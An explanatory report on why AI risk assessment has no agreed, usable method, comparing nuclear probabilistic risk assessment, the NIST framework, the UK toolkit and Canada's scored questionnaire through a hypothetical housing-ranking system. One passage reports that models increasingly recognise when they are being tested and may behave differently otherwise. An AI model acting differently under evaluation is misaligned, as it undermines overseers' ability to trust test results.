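# Why there is no agreed, usable method for assessing AI risk

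## What a risk assessment must settle, and what AI lacks

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could do, estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be, and judging whether the risk is tolerable. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies broadly agree that it should be done. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI developers signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 all ask the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to do it. Few rules explain how. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that these three largely leave the method undefined. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

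A method for assessing risk is operational if two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach similar results and know what follows from them. It has consensus support if developers, regulators, researchers and representatives of the people affected accept it. Nuclear power and aviation have long had methods that come close to meeting both conditions. AI has a lot of guidance but no method that meets both, so a developer or public agency can have a duty to assess a risk without instructions that would lead a second assessor to the same answer.

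### The steps of an assessment

In a hypothetical case, a city housing agency gets more applications for a housing benefit than its staff can read in time, so it buys an AI system that ranks them by urgency. Caseworkers start at the top of the list. A family that the system ranks too low may wait months for help, or lose its home before anyone reads its application.

An assessor would begin by defining which system, uses and people the assessment covers. The software only produces a ranking, and the harm depends on what caseworkers do with it, so an assessment of the software alone would miss most of what matters. The scope should also include unintended but foreseeable uses. For example, a manager might reject the bottom fifth of the list unread to save time.

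The assessment must next set acceptance criteria, which define how much risk is tolerable. The agency might decide that no more than 5 in every 1,000 urgent applications may wait longer than thirty days. It needs to set that figure before it sees any results, because afterwards it would be tempted to put the limit just above whatever the system achieved.

Identification then produces a list of hazards, which are potential sources of harm, along with the events they could set off and the consequences. One hazard here is a model that learned from past decisions in which caseworkers undervalued applicants with irregular pay. Another is a scanner that misreads handwritten forms. Analysis estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. Evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the agency adds safeguards and repeats the process. Somebody must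 finally accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.

The order comes from ISO 31000, the general risk standard of the International Organization for Standardization. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses it to sort the field's unsolved problems. The standard counts only identification, analysis and evaluation as "risk assessment", and places scope and criteria in the earlier planning. An organisation can therefore carry out every step the standard calls assessment and still be unable to reach a verdict, because nobody set a criterion at the start.

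Risk management includes risk assessment, along with safeguards, monitoring of the system in use, record-keeping and consultation. Impact assessment overlaps with risk assessment. It describes whom a system will affect and how, and it may measure and rank those effects, but it need not estimate how probable each effect is or set a limit on how much is acceptable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists impact assessment as one of fourteen tools for analysing and evaluating AI risk.

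### Two definitions of risk

The word "risk" has two standard meanings, and what an assessor looks for depends on which one they use. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. That effect can be good or bad, so the definition covers a system that works faster than planned as well as a lawsuit. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so it excludes good outcomes.

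Suppose the ranking system halves the average waiting time but also puts eighty urgent families a year at the bottom of the list. A risk officer who works from ISO 31000 may weigh the faster service, the saved salaries and the chance of a court case together and judge the overall result favourable. The eighty families count only so far as the agency includes their welfare among its objectives. An assessor who works from Guide 51 starts with the harm to those families. The faster service may matter later, when someone judges whether that harm is acceptable, but it does not reduce the estimate of harm. Both have followed an international document correctly, yet their reports would differ.

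Ziosi and colleagues take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and most of their content from Guide 51, because they argue that protecting life and physical integrity comes first where safety is critical. That priority seems right for a model that might help someone attack a water supply. It fits less well when the harm is discrimination or the loss of a legal right, since such harms have no obvious scale of severity.

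### What an operational method looks like

The safety definition becomes a working method once someone can supply both the probability and the severity, and nuclear engineers worked out how to do this for reactors. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees, two kinds of diagram, to estimate how likely a complex engineered system is to fail catastrophically. This approach is called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers break down a disaster that has never happened into smaller failures that do happen and put a probability on each, so they don't have to guess how often the disaster would occur.

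An event tree runs forward from something that goes wrong. Take a reactor, with made-up figures, in which a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years. An emergency pump should then replace the lost water, and it fails 1 time in 100. If it fails, operators connect a reserve supply by hand, and they fail 1 time in 10. An accident follows only if the pump and the operators both fail, so its frequency is the product of the three numbers:

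1/100 per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per year

The whole tree has three endings.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The pump works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 a year, about once in 101 years |
| The pump fails, the operators succeed | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00009 a year, about once in 11,000 years |
| The pump fails, the operators fail | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00001 a year, once in 100,000 years |

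The frequencies add up to 0.01 per year, or one pipe break in 100 years, so the tree accounts for everything that can follow from the break.

The pump's failure rate comes from a fault tree, which works backward from the failure to its possible causes. If the pump fails whenever its motor does not start (6 times in 1,000) or its valve sticks (4 times in 1,000), the rates add up to very nearly 10 in 1,000. Where a failure needs two independent faults at once, engineers multiply the rates instead. Motors and valves are ordinary parts that fail often enough for records to exist.

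The multiplication is correct only if the operators' 1 in 10 is their failure rate when the pump has already failed. If the power cut that stopped the pump also darkens the control room, and the operators then always fail, the accident happens once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as first calculated. Much of the value of drawing a tree comes from finding such links between failures.

To judge whether an estimated one accident in 100,000 years is acceptable, the assessor needs a criterion from outside the calculation. Ziosi and colleagues cite the limits in the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. If the accident in the tree would kill someone, its frequency lies between these limits, so the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Training that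 cut the operators' failures from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200 would reduce the frequency to one accident in 2 million years, below the lower limit. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, a limit set by the regulator rather than the aircraft makers.

The method therefore relies on a list of the ways the plant can fail, data on how often parts and people fail, and an agreed criterion set by someone other than the operator. If any of these is missing, the risk can still be calculated, but the result means little. Even good numbers need careful interpretation because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, a quantitative score makes comparison easy but can also hide uncertainty and give readers a false sense of precision.

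### Why the method does not carry over to AI

The housing agency could draw an event tree too, with a wrong ranking as the initiating event and caseworkers and appeals as the safeguards. Suppose the agency gets 10,000 applications a year and the system ranks 2 percent of them far too low. If caseworkers catch half of those 200 errors and appeals correct one in five of the remaining 100, that leaves the eighty families.

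The tree is quick to draw, but the agency would struggle to fill it with real figures. Anyone can check whether a pump delivers water, but deciding whether an application deserved rank 300 or rank 900 takes a separate and disputable judgement of urgency, and the 2 percent depends on that judgement. The caseworkers' figure also depends on the system's, because people who work beside a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it. Bengio and colleagues name this habit, called automation bias, as a limit on human oversight of AI. A more accurate model could therefore weaken the caseworkers' safeguard. Appeals help only families who know that a ranking delayed them.

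The total also doesn't show who the families are. If 60 of the 80 come from the 1,000 applicants who filled in the form in a second language, the failure affects 6 percent of that group and about 0.2 percent of everyone else. The agency has no equivalent of the British nuclear limits to use in judging whether 80 families in total, or 60 in that group, is too many.

The method is even harder to apply to general-purpose models. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to classical probabilistic risk assessment's assumption that engineers can identify failure modes in advance. Engineers cannot list every way a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, might fail, because it works in open-ended settings, produces outputs by a process that even its makers cannot follow, and can fail in ways that hide the error. Failure data are also scarce. Public databases of AI incidents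 depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that these may over-represent events that drew publicity rather than the most probable or most severe ones. Many safeguards are also too new to have a track record. Researchers are adapting the nuclear method to these conditions, but Jackson and colleagues say the combined approach that AI needs is still being developed.

### Evidence of the gap

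AI may need a different method from reactors, but surveys of the field suggest that nobody has yet supplied one. An early survey, *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023), collected 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk in November 2022. Governments, companies and non-profits had published them for practical use. The survey left out the most abstract documents, so its sample favours concrete guidance. Nine of the frameworks came from government agencies. Half of the 16 had the word "impact" in their titles, a sign of how loosely people use terms such as "risk" and "impact".

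Three of the 16 offered general advice with no set procedure. The other 13 each set out a procedure, always some form of questionnaire or checklist.

A questionnaire can be a real method if two people would answer it the same way, but Xia and colleagues found little to ensure this. The answers came mainly from the assessors' own judgement, which reflected their biases and experience. A couple of online tools computed scores automatically, which made the arithmetic repeatable, but the answers were still subjective. The frameworks were often unclear about what information a step needed, who should take part and what the step should produce. None explicitly distinguished the source of harm from the people exposed to it or from the system weaknesses that allowed it.

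The frameworks were weakest on residual risk. Only two mentioned the risks that remain after safeguards or that the safeguards themselves create. In the one from the Australian state of New South Wales, this was just one more question for the assessor to answer: "Are there any residual risks?" Nuclear engineers do their entire calculation to answer that question.

The survey closed in the month ChatGPT appeared, so it provides little information about general-purpose models. It also examined only what the documents contained, not how well assessments turned out when people followed them.

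By February 2026, many more tools were available. Bengio and colleagues, a group of more than 100 experts whose work governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describe methods ranging from benchmarks (standardised tests) to safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting). They caution that not every method will suit every developer, and they aim to describe current practice, not to prescribe which methods to use. A reader who wants to assess a model therefore has many methods to choose from but no agreed order in which to apply them. Two companies could choose different methods, both stay within current practice, and produce results that nobody can compare.

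Their findings match what the nuclear method needs and AI lacks. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Part of the reason is that test results are a poor guide to how a system will behave outside the test. In one experiment that they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Models are also increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently at other times. And if a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its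 weaknesses, finds none, that does not show that the risk is low.

AI also lacks an agreed criterion for how much risk is acceptable. The company that builds a model decides before release how much risk from it is tolerable, and Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating that decision.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, warns that clear evidence may arrive too late for policymakers to act on it.

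The most recent and bluntest verdict comes from Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Their paper, published in September 2026, states that there is currently no consensus on what the state of the art is in AI risk modelling, or on what best practice should involve. This matters legally as well as scientifically, because the European code sets "state of the art" as its standard. Jackson and colleagues study catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks, and some forms of loss of control. They set aside questions specific to algorithmic bias, so the older survey by Xia and colleagues is more relevant to a system like the housing agency's.

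### Three kinds of open problem

An agreed method can be missing for different reasons, and what to do about it depends on the reason. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of the risk management process, from planning to mitigation, and listed 39 unsolved problems, which they sorted into three categories.

Eight of them reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. One is how to design tests of a model's abilities that stay valid and reproducible when small changes in a prompt's wording can shift the result and the models themselves keep changing. Another is how much access outside evaluators should get. Those who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, but deeper access makes developers more worried about theft and misuse.

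Nineteen problems, almost half, arise because AI practice conflicts with established risk management or poses a challenge that established methods cannot handle. The clearest example is the criterion for accepting a risk. Nuclear and aviation regulators limit how often harm may occur. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger set safeguards when a model reaches them. But risk depends on more than ability. The same skill at writing attack code leads to more or less damage depending on who can use the model, what else the attackers need and how well their targets defend themselves. A threshold that leaves these out gives no likelihood of harm, so an assessor has nothing to compare with a limit on how often harm may occur.

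The remaining twelve problems are shortcomings in implementation, where people agree on what to do and then do it badly or not at all. Under several risk frameworks, organisations should look beyond a system's intended use, but Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways others might misuse their systems. They also class the choice of baselines as an implementation problem. Developers often report marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to an existing situation, but one compares its model with its own previous release, another with a competitor's product, and another with an earlier state of the world. If every developer measures against the latest model on the market, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing.

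The labels call for different remedies. Research can fill in missing knowledge. Where AI practice conflicts with established methods, somebody has to change the practice or the standard. Where implementation is the problem, incentives, clearer instructions and enforcement are more promising than further studies, which may change very little. Counting the labels by stage shows where each kind of effort is needed.

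| Stage | Lack of scientific consensus | Conflict with established risk management | Poor implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (scope, objectives, criteria) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Identification | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 19 | 12 |

Five of the eight scientific disputes concern analysis, the stage at which assessors estimate likelihood and severity. None concerns planning or evaluation, the stages at which someone sets the criteria and decides whether a risk is acceptable. This suggests that better measurement would improve the estimates but do little to settle which risks are acceptable. For example, the housing agency could learn exactly how many urgent families its system delays and still have no agreed limit on how many delays are acceptable.

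The counts deserve some caution, though. Ziosi and colleagues present their list as illustrative, and they warn that a stage may have few entries because researchers haven't explored it enough to state its problems clearly. The labels are also matters of judgement. For example, Ziosi and colleagues classify the question of how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harm as a conflict with established risk management, but a critic could just as well call it a lack of consensus.

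## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in the United States

The main American attempt to supply a method for assessing AI risk is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for any sector, any use and organisations of any size. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so the framework has an effect only where organisations choose to use it.

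NIST staff explained why the framework was needed in a presentation, *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. Many sets of AI principles had appeared, but they "remained too high-level for implementers". The framework was meant to turn them into concrete targets and actions.

The framework has a good claim to consensus support. NIST worked on it for 18 months, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed. NIST calls the result a "consensus resource" on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

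The contributors settled on a process, which is easier to agree on than a limit. When NIST invited comments on the first draft in 2022, it asked whether the draft was specific enough and whether it was flexible enough to last. Those aims are in tension, and NIST mostly favoured flexibility. Its earlier concept paper had proposed three parts: a core of instructions, profiles that adapt the core to particular settings, and tiers, which in NIST's cybersecurity framework grade how rigorous an organisation's risk management is. The finished AI framework has a core and profiles but no tiers.

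### The four functions

NIST defines risk by an event's probability and the size of its consequences. As in ISO 31000, those consequences can be good or bad. But NIST counts harm to individuals, communities and society as well as to the organisation, so the housing agency would have to count the eighty delayed families.

The core groups its instructions under four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies, its staff training and who answers for which decision. At the housing agency, a senior executive would take responsibility for the ranking system. Under Map, the agency establishes the context by writing down what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what could go wrong. By the end it should know enough for a first "go/no-go" decision. Under Measure, it tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, using quantitative methods,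 qualitative methods or both. Under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first and what to do about them.

Each function has categories and subcategories, with 37 subcategories in Govern and Map alone. Most describe a desirable result without saying how to reach it. One in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Another calls for the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact" and suggests sources such as public incident reports and experience with similar systems. Nuclear engineers use event trees and fault trees for this work, but the subcategory gives no method for it. If one assessor estimated eight delayed families and another estimated eight hundred from the same evidence, both could record the subcategory as complete.

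NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered set of steps. Once an organisation has its governance in place, it may take the functions in any order and select only some of the subcategories. A companion Playbook suggests practical actions, which are also optional. The drawback is that an agency can set its risk tolerance after seeing the results, although NIST expects most users to begin with the Map function, where they set it.

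### NIST's list of measurement difficulties

In its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST lists seven reasons why AI risk is hard to measure. The housing agency would probably face all of them.

The agency bought its system from a vendor, which may measure risk differently or may not disclose how it measures risk at all. The timing of the measurement also affects the result, because some risks stay hidden early on and grow as the system or its surroundings change. Laboratory results may not match real use, where forms arrive creased and caseworkers are in a hurry. New risks can also emerge after deployment if, for example, applicants learn which phrases move them up the list. NIST recommends tracking such risks and "considering techniques for measuring them", but leaves the agency to find the techniques.

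Some systems are inscrutable, either because nobody can explain their outputs or because the developer documented them badly. A human baseline is often missing too. To know whether the system makes things worse, the agency needs to know how well caseworkers did without it, and it may never have kept records. Even good records might not help much if caseworkers used to read applications in order of arrival, because they never produced a ranking to compare with the system's.

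The remaining and most general difficulty is what NIST calls a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness. Existing metrics can oversimplify, miss differences between groups, or be gamed. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show whether it is high or low. More than three and a half years later, Jackson and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement about risk modelling.

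### Why NIST sets no risk tolerance

NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and argues that the right level depends on the use and on the organisation's priorities and resources, and changes over time. NIST says organisations should follow any limits set by law or by the rules of their sector. Where there are none, they should "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves, and can then use the framework to manage risks against it. NIST concedes that where organisations cannot determine how much risk to tolerate, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable.

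The framework gives one instruction about when to stop. Development and deployment should cease if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. The organisation still has to judge what counts as severe.

The definition of risk tolerance fits a company that risks its own money better than it fits a housing agency. The agency decides how much risk to accept, but the applicants bear most of it. NIST encourages organisations to consult the people a system may affect but gives those people no say over how much risk is acceptable.

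### Two agencies, the same evidence

Suppose a northern and a southern city buy the same ranking system and get identical results in a trial. Each has 10,000 applicants a year, and 1,000 of them fill in the form in a second language.

| Urgent families who wait too long, per year | Caseworkers alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language applicants (1,000) | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |
| Everyone else (9,000) | 110 (1.2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
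| Total | 130 | 80 |

The northern agency requires the system to delay fewer urgent families than caseworkers did. The number delayed falls by 50, so the agency deploys the system. The southern agency requires that no group of applicants fare worse than before. Delays among second-language applicants triple, so the agency does not deploy it. Both agencies wrote down their risk tolerance before the trial, consulted applicants, measured the groups separately and had an executive sign the decision. Both followed the framework, which gives no basis for saying that either made a mistake.

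The two agencies disagree at the subcategory on risk tolerance, but they could have disagreed earlier. If one had no records of the caseworkers' performance, it might have compared the system with an ideal of no delays. One might have classed the loss of a home as severe harm, which would trigger NIST's instruction to stop, while the other counted only a late payment. Anti-discrimination law, which NIST expects users to follow, might force both to the same answer, but the law would then be supplying a criterion that the framework lacks.

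### The case for flexibility, and its limits

A framework for every sector can hardly set one limit for all of them, because any single number would be wrong for most users. A limit on delayed housing applications is of no use to a hospital that wants software to detect tumours. Fixing a metric too early could also do harm, because people easily game metrics. Many failures of risk management are also organisational. If nobody at an agency knows which AI systems it runs or who may switch them off, an inventory and a named executive will help more than a better estimate of risk.

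Flexibility also makes it easier for others to build on the framework. NIST publishes "crosswalks" that relate it to other documents, and collects examples of its use. The consultancy KPMG reports that NIST has drafted a profile on AI and cybersecurity for use alongside it. Profiles are the most promising way to get more specific instructions, because they adapt the core to one setting and to the user's risk tolerance. NIST gives fair housing as one possible subject. If housing agencies jointly wrote such a profile with a common limit, the northern and southern cities would have to reach the same verdict.

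Even wide use of the framework would not show that it reduces harm. When NIST published version 1.0, it left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to future work and had not yet developed metrics for them.

Critics object that the framework provides no way to rank or compare AI systems. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a good outline of governance with no method for turning likelihood and impact into a score. An overseer using it cannot tell whether a chatbot that invents facts is more dangerous than a recommendation system that slowly becomes less accurate. Cybersecurity specialists, by contrast, have standard scales for rating software vulnerabilities. *CORTEX* proposes a scoring system for AI, and Canada's scored questionnaire for government AI is an official attempt at one.

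The criticism is right about choosing which systems to examine first, because a city with twenty AI systems and enough staff to examine three would benefit from a common score, and NIST only advises starting with the risks the city judges highest. But a score would not have reconciled the northern and southern agencies, because they already agreed on every number.

### The generative AI profile and the revisions since 2025

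A 2023 executive order by President Biden gave NIST 270 days to write a generative AI companion to the framework, according to Hyperproof's *Navigating the NIST AI*. NIST released its Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the profile helps organisations identify risks unique to generative AI and proposes actions that fit their goals and priorities. The profile gave users more specific guidance, but they still used their own goals as the standard.

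The Trump administration kept the framework but ordered changes to its content. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST still described the revision as in progress in August 2026, so organisations continue to use version 1.0. The order most directly affects a category of Govern that gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". Removing the references would not fill the framework's main gaps, which concern measurement methods and risk tolerance.

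On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not rewrite old documents. By the next day, NIST had renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

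NIST has started work that could fill some of the gaps. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In July it introduced a platform for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform may help with the shortage of agreed metrics, although performance is only one factor in risk.

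Draft guidance from October comes closer to what the critics want. In *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST proposes that organisations combine their technology risks, including those from "super intelligence", and express them in financial, mission and reputational terms. Executives could then compare an AI risk with any other. But they would be comparing risks from the organisation's point of view, so delays affecting eighty families would count as a cost, a failure of the agency's mission or bad publicity.

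### The ISO standards

Two international standards from 2023 take a similar approach. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI and leaves organisations to set their own criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which makes compliance easier to check than with NIST's framework.

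Muhammad and colleagues cite studies in logistics and health care that found organisations gained resilience, reputation and customer trust after adopting ISO/IEC 42001. They also note that the standard does not classify AI failures or provide a way to score a system's risk. A certificate shows that an organisation runs a risk process, so the northern and southern agencies could both hold one. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the European standard for managing the risks of high-risk AI is backed by a law.

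### The British toolkit

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, is meant to make this kind of process usable by people who are not risk specialists. It gives public bodies a long list of questions in nine categories, a workbook for recording risks and a dashboard. Teams score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. The toolkit also states what many of the scores mean, which NIST's framework does not.

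| Score | Likelihood | Impact, if the harm is a delay in getting a service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 5–20% | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | 20–50% | 4–8 hours |
| 4 | 50–80% | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over 24 hours |

A British housing department could apply the scales to the eighty families in a few minutes. An extra month's wait for an urgent family has an impact score of 5. The likelihood score depends on how the team words the risk. If the risk is that at least one family a year will suffer such a delay, it is almost certain and scores 5, so the overall score is 25, the maximum. If the risk is that any given applicant will suffer one, the probability is 80 in 10,000, or 0.8 percent, which scores 1, so the overall score is 5. The guidance does not specify which wording to use, or over what period to estimate the probability.

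The bands are also wide, so a delay of 25 hours scores the same as one of thirty days. A catastrophe with a 4 percent chance and one with a one-in-a-million chance both get a total of 5, below a likely but minor nuisance, which gets 8. The bands for harms to fairness or public trust are defined only by adjectives such as "noticeable" and "severe", and teams are to consult experts and choose a sensible score.

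A department judges whether a score is acceptable by comparing it with its risk appetite, the toolkit's term for how much risk the department is willing to take. The government considers this the hardest part of any risk toolkit. It offers a sample table with five levels, from "averse" to "eager", and tells departments to adapt and replace the examples. On fairness, a department with a "minimal" appetite accepts a "low chance" of repercussions for people's rights, while a "cautious" one accepts "little chance" of a significant impact. The guidance describes these levels in words and does not specify which numerical scores a cautious department may accept.

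Even so, the toolkit is a step forward because two departments that disagree can see whether they differ over likelihood, impact or risk appetite, and focus their argument there. The government also encourages departments to log their AI risks and share the logs with its central digital team. If they also record which risks led to harm, later versions could base the likelihood scores on experience, as nuclear engineers do.

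## Canada's scored questionnaire for government AI

Canada's federal government decided in advance what follows from a score, whereas the British toolkit leaves that to each department. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The score puts the system in one of four levels, each with its own duties. The requirement is part of the Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect on 1 April 2019. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting NIST's framework to Canadian rules, which is also the source for the 2019 date.

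Canada's algorithmic impact assessment produces a structured score, although Muhammad and colleagues list such assessments among the tools that offer commentary without one. Two officials who give the same answers get the same score, level and duties, which neither NIST's framework nor the British toolkit ensures. It is less clear whether two officials assessing the same system would give the same answers.

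### From answers to a level

The directive binds federal institutions, so suppose the housing benefit is federal. The agency could not skip the questionnaire just because caseworkers make the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover systems that support a decision as well as those that make one.

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (measures that reduce risk). The risk questions fall into six areas, and their points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Some concern the people the system serves, or whether anyone can explain how it reaches its outputs. Others concern its effects on health, income and rights, and how long those effects last. Whether anyone can score rights at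 all is a separate dispute. The last column below gives made-up points for the housing system.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Housing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The housing system scored 98 of 169 points, or 58 percent, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25 percent, Level II (moderate) covers 26 to 50 percent, Level III covers 51 to 75 percent, and Level IV (very high) covers anything above 75 percent.

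The agency can then earn up to 77 mitigation points for steps such as consulting the people affected, checking data quality, keeping audit trails and offering a way to appeal. If it earns at least 80 percent of them, it deducts 15 percent from the raw score:

98 × 0.85 = 83.3, and 83.3 ÷ 169 = 49.3 percent

The same system is now at Level II. The threshold is 80 percent of 77 points, or 61.6, so an agency with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction and an agency with 62 gets the full deduction. The deduction is also the same whether the measures would prevent one wrongful delay or fifty.

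Officials who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the agency gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look less risky. If the vendor refuses to explain how it built the ranking system, and the missing answers remove 15 risk points, the raw score falls to 83, or 49 percent. The agency then reaches Level II without any mitigation, only because it knows less. The Canadian rule counts an unknown risk as low, although NIST warns that a risk nobody can measure may be high or low.

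The questionnaire also gives slightly more points to questions about data than to questions about impact on people. A system with every possible impact point and none in the other areas would score 31 percent, or "moderate impact". No real system would score like that, but a simple program that uses little data could do serious harm and still get a lower level than its effects suggest.

### What the level requires

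The main duties below come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Some details may have changed, because the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

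| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
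| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

Departments at every level must also test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes and tell clients how to challenge a decision.

One mitigation point could move the housing agency's system from Level III to Level II. At Level II, the agency no longer needs its top official's approval, and the rule that a human must make the final decision no longer applies. A manager who set the system to refuse the bottom fifth of applications automatically would break that rule at Level III but not at Level II.

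Even with a correct level, an agency would still have to decide whether to use the system, because the questionnaire sets no limit on acceptable harm. The northern and southern agencies would get the same level and the same duties, and could still disagree about whether to use it. Level IV comes closest to having a limit, since the Treasury Board can refuse approval, but the directive sets no amount of harm at which the Board must refuse.

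### How departments have used it

Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The article also relayed criticism that a questionnaire may be a weak evaluation tool and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

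The immigration department, IRCC, later became the main user. It reported in a reply to a parliamentary question, *CIMM* (2023), that it had published more assessments than any other federal body and that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. It also had a perfect score on the compliance questions in a government management review. This is evidence that the department followed the procedure, but not that the scores in its assessments were right.

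The Treasury Board Secretariat team that oversees the tool calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The tool's requirements and scoring algorithm have changed, so scores from different versions may not be comparable. The Secretariat recommends that people from several fields fill in the questionnaire together. This advice makes sense, because a programmer may know how the ranking works but not how a month's delay affects a family. But it also suggests that the result depends on who fills in the form.

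The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a system for managing a backlog of claims. The system received a raw score of 30 under an earlier version of the tool, which placed it at Level I. Because the answers are published, outsiders can read and dispute them, which they can't do when an agency keeps its risk ratings private.

Departments score their own systems, and peer review is a partial check on this. The Government of Canada (2025) expects reviewers to examine the questionnaire and its supporting documents as well as the system. However, Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the experts who might notice the error. No published trial appears to have had separate teams score the same system, so nobody can say how often two departments would reach the same level.

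The completed questionnaire may leave out important information. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a critical study of Canada's public register of government AI, draws on research showing that an algorithm's outputs are often not enough to hold anyone accountable. How a system behaves also depends on office routines and data handling that may not be documented. In the housing agency, caseworkers who stop checking the ranking could do more damage than a flaw in the software.

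### The arithmetic of ratings

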